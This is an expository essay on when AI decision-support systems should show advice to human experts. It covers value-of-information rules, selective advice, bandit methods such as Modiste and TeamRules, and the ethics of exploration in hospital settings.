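On the ward, the doctor is wrong about 15% of typical patients without the advice and 7% with it, so the advice has a value of 8 percentage points. For atypical patients, the advice raises her error rate from 15% to 31%, so its value is −16 points. When every decision is either right or wrong, the value is the share of cases in which the advice corrects a mistake minus the share in which it causes one. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the advice corrects a mistake for 7.8% of atypical patients and causes one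 for 23.8%.

The value of information is the causal effect that showing the advice has on the person's decision. Nobody can observe it for one doctor and one patient, because she can't see the same patient for the first time both with and without the advice. Asking for her judgement first and then showing her the advice approximates this comparison. But a doctor who knows that advice is coming may think less carefully about her first answer, or defend it afterwards. This procedure therefore measures the value of a second opinion, which may differ from the value of advice shown from the start.

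A hospital can still estimate the average value of advice over many cases if the cases that come with advice are chosen at random, or nearly so. Ordinary records can be very misleading. Suppose doctors consult the program only about hard cases, where it lowers their error rate from 30% to 25%, and decide the easy cases alone with an error rate of 5%. The error rate in the records is then 25% with advice and 5% without, even though the advice helped.

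Giacchetta and colleagues' email data avoid this problem because an earlier study randomly assigned 300 people to judge emails either alone or with a model's prediction. Their image data combine two experiments, one with help and one without, so the estimates depend on the two groups of participants being alike. In both cases the estimated value of showing advice is an average over people, so a rule based on it for when to show advice suits the average participant. Methods that learn a separate rule for each person during use have to gather their own evidence.

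### Which cases to show

Once the hospital has these values, the best rule is simple. Let $d(x) = 1$ if the system shows its advice for a case and 0 if it withholds it. The expected error is

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}[r_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}[d(x)\,\mathrm{VoI}(x)].$$

The first term is the error without any advice, which no showing rule can change. The rule should therefore collect as much value as possible, by showing advice wherever the value is positive and nowhere else. If the system may show advice in at most a share $B$ of cases, it should start with the most valuable ones and stop when the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. In symbols, it shows advice if

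$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) \ge \max\{0,\, q_{1-B}\},$$

where $q_{1-B}$ is the value that only a share $B$ of cases exceed. No other rule can do better, because swapping a shown case for a withheld one of higher value always reduces the error.

With a budget of 30%, the ward's system shows advice for 300 typical patients, which produces 24 more correct decisions than having no machine. With a budget of 70%, it shows advice for all 500 typical patients and leaves the rest of the budget unused. Chen and colleagues' penalty for each piece of advice works the same way.

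In practice the hospital has only estimates. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that a rule using an estimated value can be worse than never showing anything, but only by a limited amount. If the estimates have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ and the system shows advice in a share $\hat{B}$ of cases with a threshold of $\hat\lambda$, the added error is at most

$$\sqrt{\hat{B}}\,\varepsilon - \hat\lambda \hat{B}.$$

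Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10 percentage points, and the system shows advice in a quarter of cases with a threshold of 5 points. The bound is then 0.0375, or almost four extra mistakes per 100 patients. To rule out harm while showing advice equally often, the system would need a threshold of 20 points.

The email task shows the risk of a large budget. People working alone were about 79% accurate, and always showing them the model's prediction lowered this to about 76%. Selective advice with a budget of 30% raised accuracy to about 81%, but with larger budgets it fell to slightly below what people achieved alone. At those larger budgets the threshold was zero, so the system showed the prediction even when its estimated value was barely positive, including for emails where the true value was negative.

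In the other task, people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, and the advice was a short list of labels likely to contain the right one. Always showing the list raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. Showing it selectively raised accuracy to about 86% when it could be shown for up to 90% of the images.

The gain on emails is small and uncertain. The test set had only 200 emails, so two percentage points is about four emails. The paper's confidence intervals come from retraining the model several times and testing it on that same set, so they don't measure how the result would vary with other emails or other people.

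### Why uncertainty is a poor substitute

An easier rule is to show advice whenever a case looks hard. Giacchetta and colleagues tested this by ranking cases by a model's uncertainty about the right answer. On emails, accuracy fell steadily as the advice budget grew and never exceeded what people achieved alone. An uncertainty score is never negative, so it can't be used to tell when advice would do harm, and the rule always uses its whole budget. On images, where the advice was usually good, the rule did better, but it matched the value-based rule only once nearly every image came with advice.

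On the ward, the program would probably be least certain about the atypical patients. If it showed advice only for them, the doctor would get 770 of the 1,000 cases right, 80 fewer than without the program. Showing advice where the program is confident would work much better. But it would waste effort on cases that the doctor also finds easy, which can't be identified from the program's confidence.

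Showing advice only when the person feels unsure has a different flaw. Suppose a doctor follows advice half the time. On one group of scans she feels unsure and is right 60% of the time, while the machine is right 55% of the time. On another group she feels certain and is right 80% of the time, while the machine is right 95% of the time. Advice lowers her accuracy by 2.5 points on the first group and raises it by 7.5 points on the second. A system that waited for her to feel unsure would show advice only on the first group, where it makes her less accurate.

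### When contradicting the expert has a cost

The doctor's confidence is still useful, because it helps to predict whether she will accept advice that contradicts her. Wolczynski and colleagues build this prediction into their method, TeamRules, which gives advice in the form of short if-then rules. It works as follows:

1. The expert decides a set of training cases and states how confident she is in each decision.
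2. She sees recommendations from an ordinary model, and the system records which of the contradictory ones she accepts.
3. A second model learns from these records to predict what she will accept.
4. The system searches for the set of rules that gives the lowest expected loss for her final decisions.

The search starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything alone. It repeatedly picks a case that contributes to the loss and adds or removes a rule to correct it. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the rules worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set of rules.

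The loss includes a cost $\alpha$ for the effort of resolving each disagreement. If $\alpha = 0.1$, ten contradictions cost as much as one wrong decision. The later version of the method, in *The Value of AI Advice*, reduces to a short test when there are two possible answers and all mistakes count equally. Let $q$ be the probability that the advice is right and $p$ the probability that she accepts it. The advice is worth giving if

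$$p(2q - 1) > \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, an expert who accepts half of such advice should receive it only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. If she accepts a fifth, this threshold rises to 75%. If she accepts a tenth or less, even advice that is certain to be right isn't worth her time.

If missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm and contradicting the expert carries no penalty, advice to diagnose the disease is worth giving when it is more than 25% likely to be right. In a simulated test under these assumptions, TeamRules helped an expert correct 70% of her missed diagnoses, compared with 26% for a program that always advised. It also increased her total mistakes by 18%, almost all of them false alarms, while the other program increased them by 41%.

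The test is weaker when the expert has private information, because it estimates $q$ only from the recorded features of the case, and her disagreement is also evidence that the advice is wrong. On the ward, the program is right for about 65% of atypical patients, but for only about 25% of those on whom the doctor disagrees with it. The search for rules partly offsets this weakness, because it scores each rule on past cases using the expert's actual decisions.

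Wolczynski and colleagues' original experiments show when selection matters. They simulated experts who differed in which advice they accepted and compared TeamRules with a program that was trained only for accuracy and always advised. These are the error rates on a dataset of loan applications when contradictions cost nothing:

| Simulated expert | Alone | Always advised | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
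| Accepts advice only where she is weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Accepts advice mostly, but not only, where she is weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts advice only where she is strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

The first expert uses advice perfectly, so hiding any of it can only do harm, and learning when to hide it introduces mistakes. The third expert would be better off without a program, and TeamRules correctly gives her no advice. As the penalty for contradictions rises, showing advice selectively works better than always showing it, even with the first expert.

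*The Value of AI Advice* also simulates a heart specialist who is right about 90% of men and 60% of women but is 97.5% confident about everyone. When TeamRules contradicted her, the patient was a woman 65% of the time, although most patients were men. The program that always gave advice contradicted her more often and less accurately, and it left her worse off once her time was taken into account.

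The experiments used simulated experts, not real ones. The simulated experts accept advice according to formulas, some from earlier research on people, and the method only has to learn those formulas. TeamRules still worked with fairly inaccurate predictions of acceptance, but a real doctor may change how she responds to advice while the system is still learning.

### Rarer advice, stronger response

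Noti and Chen found signs of such a change in an experiment with 1,096 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant assessed 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each one would commit another crime or miss court if released before trial. In every condition, participants gave their own estimate first.

A risk algorithm supplied the advice, and a separate program, the advising policy, decided when to show it. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates by 250 people from an earlier experiment. It learned to predict whether the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what happened, using both estimates and a description of the defendant. This is a sensible target because the defendant either violates the terms of release or doesn't, so moving the person's estimate any distance towards a closer one reduces the error.

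| Algorithm's estimate appears | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| In every case | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| When the learned policy expects it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Whenever it really is closer | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

A perfect estimate scores 1. The linear score subtracts the size of the error, and the quadratic score subtracts its square. The learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases and chose correctly whether to show it in 74%. Participants under this policy scored significantly higher than those who saw every estimate. The last row gives the result of a perfect policy, which is impossible in practice because it requires the outcome beforehand.

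The scores are less impressive when compared with giving every defendant the same prediction. About 33% of the defendants violated their release terms, so answering 30% every time would have given a quadratic score of about 0.78, the same as the group with the learned policy. Answering 0% every time would have given a linear score of about 0.67, higher than any group's. The experiment therefore supports a claim about when to show advice much better than a claim that people and the algorithm predict well together.

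The learned policy also changed which mistakes people made. With it, participants rated 23% of harmless defendants as high-risk, down from 38% with constant advice, but they rated 51% of violators as low-risk, up from 42%. A hospital that cared most about missed diagnoses would have to train its policy to treat them as worse than false alarms.

Noti and Chen call the stronger response to rarer advice the scarcity effect. In the random condition, participants who happened to see less advice tended to adopt it more often, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Noti and Chen suspect the cause is habituation, called alert fatigue in hospitals, but they can't separate it from other causes with their design.

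If the effect is real, the value of advice in one case depends on how often the system shows advice in others, but the usual estimate treats each case separately. Suppose the doctor on the ward follows 30% of the advice when the system always shows it and 70% when the system shows it selectively. She then makes 835 correct decisions with constant advice and 885 with selective advice. Following constant advice less often helps her patients, because that advice does more harm than good overall.

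Constant advice may also weaken people's independent judgement. Participants who worked alone gave an estimate of 0% in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave 0%, and participants who saw all its estimates almost never did. Participants advised under the learned policy gave 0% in 11% of cases.

### The case for showing everything

The two much simpler alternatives to a learned showing rule are always showing the advice and never showing it. On emails, selective advice reached 81%, compared with 79% for never showing it. On images, it reached 86%, compared with 85% for always showing it. Noti and Chen's policy raised the quadratic score by 0.011 over constant advice. On the ward, selective advice gains four percentage points over the better simple rule, but that is because the program handles half the patients badly and the staff know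 which half. Gains of one or two points may not justify the work of building, checking and defending a filter.

The program could show weak advice with a warning instead of hiding it. For an atypical patient, the ward's program could report that it is right about only 65% of such patients. A doctor who used this information well would keep to her own judgement whenever she and the program disagreed. If she also followed all the advice on typical patients, she would get 900 cases right, ten more than with selective advice. But real people may find weak advice harder to ignore. In the model of *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a recommendation changes the decision-maker's preferences as well as her beliefs, and she follows it too often. A risk score can have the same effect, because she reads a recommendation into it, and she can decide worse than she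 would with no score. One remedy in the paper is to withhold mid-range scores, which may give her little information anyway. A hospital would need to test whether a warning works as well as withholding the advice, and it should test the warning first because a warning hides nothing.

The objection to a hidden filter remains even if the filter works. Always showing the advice on atypical patients corrects about 39 mistakes and causes about 119. Withholding it is better overall, but each of those 39 patients could complain that the hospital had the right answer and kept it from the doctor. Doctors accept a similar trade-off when they don't screen healthy people for a rare disease because false alarms would do more harm than the test would prevent. Withholding advice is harder to defend to a patient, and perhaps to a court, because the hospital already has the answer, whereas doctors who don't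 screen have no result to share.

Always showing the advice would largely avoid liability for withholding it, but mainly by shifting the blame to the doctor, who then has to explain every warning she overrode. This protects the software's maker more than the patient. A hospital that withholds advice would be in a better position if it had tested its rule for doing so beforehand and recorded who approved it. That might not win a negligence case, but it would give the hospital evidence that the rule prevents more mistakes than it causes.

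The need for a record is a weaker reason for showing everything, because the system can store advice without displaying it. Reviewers could then check how often the withheld advice was right. To find out whether it would have helped, they would also need the system to show it in a few randomly chosen cases where it would normally be withheld. If the ward did this for 5% of its atypical patients, or 25 people, it would cause about four extra mistakes per 1,000 patients. These extra mistakes matter, but without such a test nobody would notice if the program improved and the filter kept hiding good advice.

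The most serious danger is that the doctor takes silence for reassurance. The ward's program gives no advice about atypical patients because it is inaccurate on them, but a busy doctor may assume that it found nothing wrong. If her accuracy on these patients fell from 85% to 77%, selective advice would be no better than having no program. A message such as "no reliable advice for this patient" should reduce the risk.

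The experiments provide little evidence about this danger. When Noti and Chen's policy withheld its advice, the participant's first estimate automatically became final, so the lack of advice couldn't change it. The simulations of TeamRules also assume that withholding advice leaves the person's decision unchanged.

### Advice on request and advice after a first judgement

Letting the doctor choose when to see the advice removes the hidden filter. But she has to know when she needs advice, and the overconfident heart specialist would rarely ask. On the ward, the advice harms atypical patients twice as much as it helps typical ones, so asking helps overall only if the doctor asks about typical patients more than twice as often as about atypical ones. Most doctors would probably ask more often about the atypical patients.

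In two user studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared letting people request advice with letting their learned policy decide when to show it. Each person classified 20 emails or images and could get advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the policy decided and 77% when they decided for themselves, a statistically significant difference. On emails, accuracy was about the same, at 82% when the policy decided and 83% when people did.

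The email result may reflect how people treat advice they didn't ask for. People agreed with the model's advice 85% of the time when the policy supplied it and 96% when they had requested it. If they had adopted the model's answer whenever the policy showed it, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. On images, they agreed with the advice more than 90% of the time either way.

The lower adherence doesn't prove that people resent unrequested advice, because those who ask for advice are more likely to have no firm opinion yet and would follow it more readily anyway. Giacchetta and colleagues say that their studies don't establish a causal link between adherence and the policy's success. The studies also had no groups that always or never saw the help, so they compare two ways of choosing when to show it but can't determine whether being selective was worthwhile.

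A hospital could combine the two approaches by having the system choose when to display advice and letting the doctor open the rest. This would spare her most of the unhelpful interruptions without hiding anything from her. But she may open the advice for exactly the patients on whom it misleads her. The log would also record each time she didn't look, and someone could hold that against her after a bad outcome.

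Selective advice is far more efficient when the system asks for a first judgement, as Noti and Chen and TeamRules do, because it can then show advice only when that advice differs from the doctor's answer. On the ward, this would contradict her on about 92 typical patients and lead to the same 890 correct decisions as showing advice on all 500. Always showing advice would contradict her in 290 cases. If each disagreement takes five minutes to resolve, always showing advice would take about 24 hours of her time per 1,000 patients, compared with less than eight for the selective approach.

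But silence then has two meanings. For a typical patient, it means the program agrees with her, and under the ward's assumptions she is right in 99% of these cases. For an atypical patient, it means only that the program has no useful advice, and she is right in 85%. The screen should therefore distinguish "agrees" from "no advice", or she will trust both kinds of silence equally.

A first judgement also takes time in every case, including those where no advice follows. It doesn't suit an alarm for sepsis or cardiac arrest, which has to reach a doctor who may not be thinking about that patient.

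## Learning online what to show each person

Noti and Chen's policy used records of how earlier people responded to advice to form a rule for showing it, and that rule applies to everyone. A doctor new to the ward has no such record, and she may need help with the patients her colleagues find easy. Bhatt and colleagues built Modiste for this situation. It starts with no information about her and learns, as she works, which kind of help leads to fewer mistakes.

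### How Modiste chooses

Modiste is a contextual bandit in which the context is the case and the options are forms of support. The experiments used three: no support, a model's prediction, and "expert consensus", which shows how a group of people labelled the same case. Each round has five steps:

1. A case arrives, described by a list of numbers $x$.
2. For each form of support $a$, the system estimates the probability $\hat r_a(x)$ that this person will get such a case wrong.
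3. It picks a form of support with a low estimate, but sometimes tries one it has little data on.
4. The person sees the case and the support, and decides.
5. The system finds out whether she was right, records a loss of 0 or 1, and updates its estimates.

With perfect estimates, the best rule would be to pick the support with the lowest error for each case. Modiste credits each result to the support it showed, whether or not the person used it, so it learns each support's recommendation value, which is the value of showing it.

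One version uses LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm. It assumes that the error under each form of support is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, learns separate weights for each form, and picks the support with the lowest value of

$$\hat r_a(x) - \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

The matrix $A_a$ summarises the cases in which the system has tried support $a$. The square root is an exploration bonus. It is large when those cases were few or unlike the present one, which makes support rarely tried in similar cases look better than its record. The paper's main text adds the bonus, but the full algorithm in the appendix subtracts it. Subtracting is correct, because the bonus is meant to make the estimated loss lower.

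An invented example shows why the sign matters. All patients are typical, there are two forms of support, and $\alpha = 1$. After $n$ tries and $m$ mistakes, the estimate is $m/(1+n)$ and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$.

| Round | Score for no advice | Score for the prediction | System shows | Doctor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Nothing (a tie) | Right |
| 2 | 0 − 0.71 = −0.71 | 0 − 1 = −1 | The prediction | Right |
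| 3 | 0 − 0.71 = −0.71 | 0 − 0.71 = −0.71 | Nothing (a tie) | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.33 − 0.58 = −0.24 | 0 − 0.71 = −0.71 | The prediction | … |

With a plus sign, the scores in round 2 would be 0.71 for no advice and 1 for the prediction. The system would withhold the prediction again, and the score for no advice would keep falling as the doctor got more cases right. Unless she soon made a run of mistakes, the system would never test whether the prediction helps her.

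The other version looks up the eight most similar earlier cases. If the doctor saw the prediction in three of them and was right each time, but got two of the other five wrong unaided, her estimated error rates are 0 with the prediction and 0.4 without it, so the system shows it. This version explores by choosing at random for the first 25 cases and in one case out of ten after that, rather than by using a bonus.

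### Where personalising helped

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on two tasks. In the first, people named the animal in a photograph. The researchers distorted every photograph except those of birds so badly that people needed help. The model's prediction was right for deer and cats and wrong for everything else, and the consensus was useful only for horses and frogs. In the second task, people answered multiple-choice questions on four subjects from MMLU, a widely used test for language models. They could get answers from an older language model that was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in three subjects but only 29% in elementary mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy.

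They first simulated people whose error rates matched those of 20 real participants. For simulated people who needed different support in different cases, the table shows how far the error rate was above the lowest achievable rate, averaged over the last 10 of 100 rounds.

| Rule | Photographs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never any support | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Always the model's answer | 0.35 | 0.12 |
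| Always the consensus | 0.27 | – |
| One learned rule for everybody | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Modiste with LinUCB | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Modiste with nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 0.05 |

LinUCB did worse on photographs than the single rule for everybody, probably because error there isn't a weighted sum of the numbers describing the picture. Personalising made no difference for simulated people who did equally well with any support, and brought no statistically significant gain for those who did best with one form throughout. Learning also took longer with more options. With five forms of support for the photographs, the nearest-neighbour version's error rate was 19% after 50 rounds and 11% after 250.

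Eighty real people then took part, 30 with photographs and 50 with questions. On photographs, those using the nearest-neighbour version made significantly fewer errors than those under any other rule. On questions, people using either version of Modiste did better than those with no support, but no better than those who were always shown the language model's answer. Most participants were better off seeing the model's answer every time, so a personal rule could add little.

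The questions are closer to ordinary work than the photographs, which the researchers designed so that each kind of support would fail on most animals. The groups were also small, with five participants per rule on photographs and ten on questions. The comparison used only each participant's last ten decisions, which gives 50 decisions per rule on photographs and 100 on questions. The numbers describing each photograph came from a neural network that could itself name the animal 89.5% of the time, and a hospital with such a network would simply show its answer to the doctor.

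Advice on the ward makes a much smaller difference, a gain of 8 percentage points for typical patients and a loss of 16 for atypical ones. A hospital would need nearly 700 patients for one doctor to have a four-in-five chance of detecting these differences with a conventional test: about 240 typical and 105 atypical patients with advice, and the same numbers without. Modiste could act on weaker evidence, but it would then often make the wrong choice.

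People who were better at accepting the language model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones made fewer errors with Modiste (the correlations were −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions). Part of this is automatic, since a person shown a wrong answer has to reject it to get the question right. But one participant admitted to sometimes trusting the AI "too much, instead of thinking the answer through", and a system that only chooses when to show an answer can't correct that.

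### Searching for the best length of shortlist

A learner needs fewer patients if it can also learn from each result about the options it didn't try. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) achieves this for a system that shows a person a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set. In the main version, the person has to pick from the list. A shorter list makes her task easier but leaves out the right answer more often, and then she is bound to be wrong.

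The system builds its lists by conformal prediction. It gives each possible answer a score, which is high when the classifier rates the answer as unlikely, and lists every answer that scores below a threshold. The threshold comes from a set of past cases with known answers. If a threshold includes the right answer in 95% of those cases, it will leave it out in about 5% of new ones. With $m$ past cases there are only $m$ thresholds to choose from, and raising the threshold can only add answers to the list.

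The key assumption is that if a person picks the right answer from a list, she would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. Likewise, if she picks a wrong answer when the right one is on the list, she would also have been wrong with any longer list.

Suppose there are seven thresholds, list 1 is the shortest, and the right diagnosis first appears on list 3. The system shows list 4 and the doctor gets the diagnosis right. She would also have been right with list 3, and wrong with lists 1 and 2, which don't contain the diagnosis. Only lists 5, 6 and 7 still have no result, so the system shows the middle one, list 6, for the next patient. If she had been wrong with list 4, she would also have been wrong with lists 5, 6 and 7. Each patient provides results for at least about half of the remaining lists, so getting one result for each of 120 thresholds takes about seven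 patients instead of 120.

This changes the regret bound after $T$ patients from order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$ to order $\sqrt{T\log m\log T}$. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call the improvement exponential, which is true of the dependence on $m$. With 120 thresholds, the bound falls to about a fifth, ignoring constant factors, so reaching the same average loss takes about 1/25 as many patients. Bordt and von Luxburg's lower bound doesn't rule this out, because their worst case required programs whose results gave no information about one another.

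No experiment can test the assumption directly, because a person can see a case for the first time only once. A longer list could sometimes help. For example, a doctor who sees a rare diagnosis listed beside two common ones might reconsider a symptom she had dismissed and correctly choose one of the common ones. On average, though, people in the paper's study were more accurate with shorter lists that contained the right answer, except on very easy images. The algorithms' performance declined only gradually when the assumption was deliberately violated in some cases.

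The study collected 194,407 judgements from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier about 85%. The researchers gathered answers for every list the system could have shown with each image, so they could run any bandit algorithm on the stored answers for 1,080 rounds. No participant used a system that was still learning. The algorithms that used the assumption had clearly lower regret than the others.

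A lenient version let people choose an answer outside the list. They did worse with it than with the strict version across all competitive thresholds. This is awkward for the maker of a high-risk system, because a person who can't override an exclusion has less freedom than Article 14 of the AI Act seems to require.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the approach to a series of decisions in a game about containing wildfires. Its bandit algorithm learns how far to narrow the player's choices, and relies on small changes in the narrowing having only small effects on the results. In a study with 1,600 participants, players who used the system scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone.

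### Learning the policy from other people first

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did all the exploration with an earlier group of people. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation.

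In the first stage, 142 people answered questions while the researchers varied the support largely at random. The researchers then applied Q-learning to the stored answers. This method keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and form of support $a$, and goes through the records many times, making the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

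Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the person's next situation, $\eta$ is a small learning rate, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. One policy was meant to maximise accuracy, so it used $\gamma = 0$. Its table then only estimates how often people were right with each support in each situation, as a contextual bandit would. A second policy was meant to teach people the task, so it counted later answers that they gave without help. Neither policy changed during the experiments that followed.

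The table distinguished 64 situations, which makes 256 combinations with the four forms of support. The 142 people each made 24 decisions during the stages with support, which gave about 13 decisions per combination. Despite the limited data, the accuracy policy led to significantly higher accuracy than giving a recommendation and explanation every time, in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy demanding thinking were right 75% of the time with the accuracy policy, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. The policy meant to teach produced more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't enjoy such thinking.

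The accuracy result depends on information that no hospital has, because one of the five features of a situation was whether the AI's answer to the current question was correct. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other influences out. With this information, the policy mostly withheld help when the AI was wrong. Even so, participants scored well below the roughly 88% they could have reached by following every correct recommendation and answering the remaining questions with the usual unaided accuracy.

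In the stored data, people who enjoy demanding thinking pressed the button to request advice 52% of the time. The others pressed it only 21% of the time, so offering them the button was nearly the same as offering no advice.

### What exploration would mean for patients

Modiste has to show some people the wrong kind of support in order to find the right kind. In a quiz, this loses the person a point. If the ward showed doctors the machine's advice for a random half of patients, they would make 830 correct decisions per 1,000, compared with 850 without the machine and 890 under the best rule for when to show advice. Each random assignment therefore leads to an average of 0.06 fewer correct decisions than the best rule. With one doctor and 1,000 patients, the nearest-neighbour version would assign about 122 patients at random and cause about seven extra mistakes, even if it had the right rule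 immediately after the first 25.

That seems a small loss for a rule that gains 40 correct decisions. But if twenty doctors share the 1,000 patients and each has a personal learner, the random start alone uses up 500 patients. The extra mistakes rise to about 33, which cancels most of the gain. The ward would do much better to learn one rule for all its doctors first, and then personalise it only for doctors whose results clearly differ.

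Random assignment in medicine is usually defensible while nobody knows which option is better. An online learner starts with that uncertainty, but it shrinks as data comes in. LinUCB's exploration bonus shrinks with it, but the nearest-neighbour version still chooses at random in one case out of ten after the better option is clear. From then on, some doctors get worse support by design. The right answer may change, which justifies some exploration but hardly as much as 10%. The doctor's right to decide reduces the harm because she can reject bad advice, but it doesn't help her when the system has hidden a warning she needed.

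Consent is complicated because exploration affects both the doctor and the patient. The doctor's responses supply the data, which form a detailed record of where her judgement is weak, and a hospital could use that record against her. Bhatt and colleagues think that personalised systems will probably need explicit consent to the use of such data, and they warn that organisations could use the systems to keep people from seeing a model's output. The patient bears the consequences of a mistake but doesn't see what the system shows the doctor. A hospital could ask patients for consent beforehand, as in any trial, but it couldn't tell them fixed odds, because the odds change as the system learns. It also couldn't get consent from patients who arrive unconscious.

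The doctor also has to know that chance sometimes determines what she sees. Otherwise she may mistake a randomly blank screen for reassurance. Telling her may make her trust all the advice a little less, and an experiment that hides the randomness would not measure this effect.

Modiste receives the correct answer immediately after each decision, but many medical outcomes take weeks. If results arrive after 30 days and a doctor sees ten relevant patients a day, she will have seen 300 before the first result comes in. A version of LinUCB that waited for results before updating would choose the same support for every similar patient in that time. The system can easily avoid this by reducing the bonus as soon as it tries a form of support, because the bonus depends only on which support has been tried, not on the patient's outcome. It still has to wait for outcomes to learn which support works.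 A hospital might use a quicker measure, such as whether a senior colleague agrees with the decision the next day, but the system would then learn to choose the support most likely to produce that agreement.

Some outcomes remain unknown. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients with a head injury have a bleed, but the hospital finds out only about the patients it scans.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without advice | With advice |
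|---|---|---|
| Scans ordered | 300 | 400 |
| Bleeds found | 60 | 80 |
| Unnecessary scans | 240 | 320 |
| Bleeds missed | 40 | 20 |

If a missed bleed is as bad as ten unnecessary scans, the total loss is 640 without advice and 520 with it. But the records contain no missed bleeds, so the system counts losses of 240 and 320 and learns to withhold advice that halves the number of missed bleeds. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this error. The hospital could correct it by following up a random tenth of the patients it sent home and counting each missed bleed among them as ten. The corrected count would be right on average, though follow-up would find only about two of 20 missed bleeds.

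A learner also goes wrong when the doctor changes how she uses advice. Once she has discovered that the program is unreliable on atypical patients, she may ignore its advice on them unless it identifies something she can confirm. Advice that used to harm those patients would then help them, but a system that had stopped showing it couldn't detect the change. Discarding old cases would help, but with one doctor's patients, a system can't both adapt quickly and detect small differences. If it kept only the last 200 cases, it would never have the 480 or so typical patients needed to detect the eight-point difference.

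### Stored records, staged trials and limits

Some of the learning can happen before any patient is at risk. The program can run at first without showing its advice, which reveals how accurate it is and how well doctors do alone, but not how they respond to advice. To learn that, the hospital needs records of cases in which the doctors who saw the advice were chosen at random. It can then use those records to test a new rule for whom to show advice, counting only the cases where the rule would have made the same choice.

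HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, has followed this path. In an early study, the app sent suggestions with a probability of 60% at up to five moments a day, whatever the circumstances. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) replayed the study's records and estimated that Thompson sampling would have raised step counts by 1.6% over that fixed probability, and a new algorithm by 3.9%. Researchers then used data from the first version to set the starting assumptions of a live learning algorithm. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that this algorithm went into the field in June 2019. Its main outcome was how much a person walked soon after a suggestion, so it did not face the delays of medicine.

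Later trials kept using Thompson sampling, and each refined the algorithm or the protocol. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) proposes adding a simulated population, which researchers would update with data from each trial and use to plan the next. But old data go out of date. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the participants, technology and suggestions all changed over the four HeartSteps deployments. Even in these trials, exploration had limits, because people who receive too many suggestions get used to them or stop using the app.

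Oralytics, which sends messages encouraging people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, started with weaker data. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that its designers had 28 days of brushing records from 32 people who received no messages. Those records could show when people brush but not how they respond to a message. The designers had to learn that while the system was in use, and they did so in stages. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023 and a main trial with 70 that autumn, with about five joining every two weeks. A fault in the algorithm would have affected only a few people at first, and a separate monitoring system checked for faults. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*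 (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) lists other learning systems that have promoted exercise, supported weight loss or helped people manage mental illness. HeartSteps and Oralytics are clearly advice-only, since people decide for themselves whether to walk or brush. But their messages go to patients with no clinician in between, and a badly timed message does very little harm. They are good models of how to introduce a learning system step by step, but they don't show that a hospital may explore with sepsis warnings.

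A hospital that wanted to explore on real decisions could set a limit on the harm. On the ward, withholding advice on a typical patient reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.08, so a limit of two extra mistakes per 1,000 patients would allow 25 such tests per 1,000 patients. If the hospital already knew how well its doctors do with advice, it would need about 160 tests to show reliably that withholding advice is worse. That would take more than 6,000 patients, which is feasible for a large hospital that pools its doctors' results but far too many for one doctor. The hospital could also exclude urgent alarms from testing and stop testing an option once the evidence against it is strong.

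American device law allows some of this learning. The FDA doesn't review changes to advisory software that falls outside its device rules. The maker of a device usually needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, however, federal law has allowed the maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

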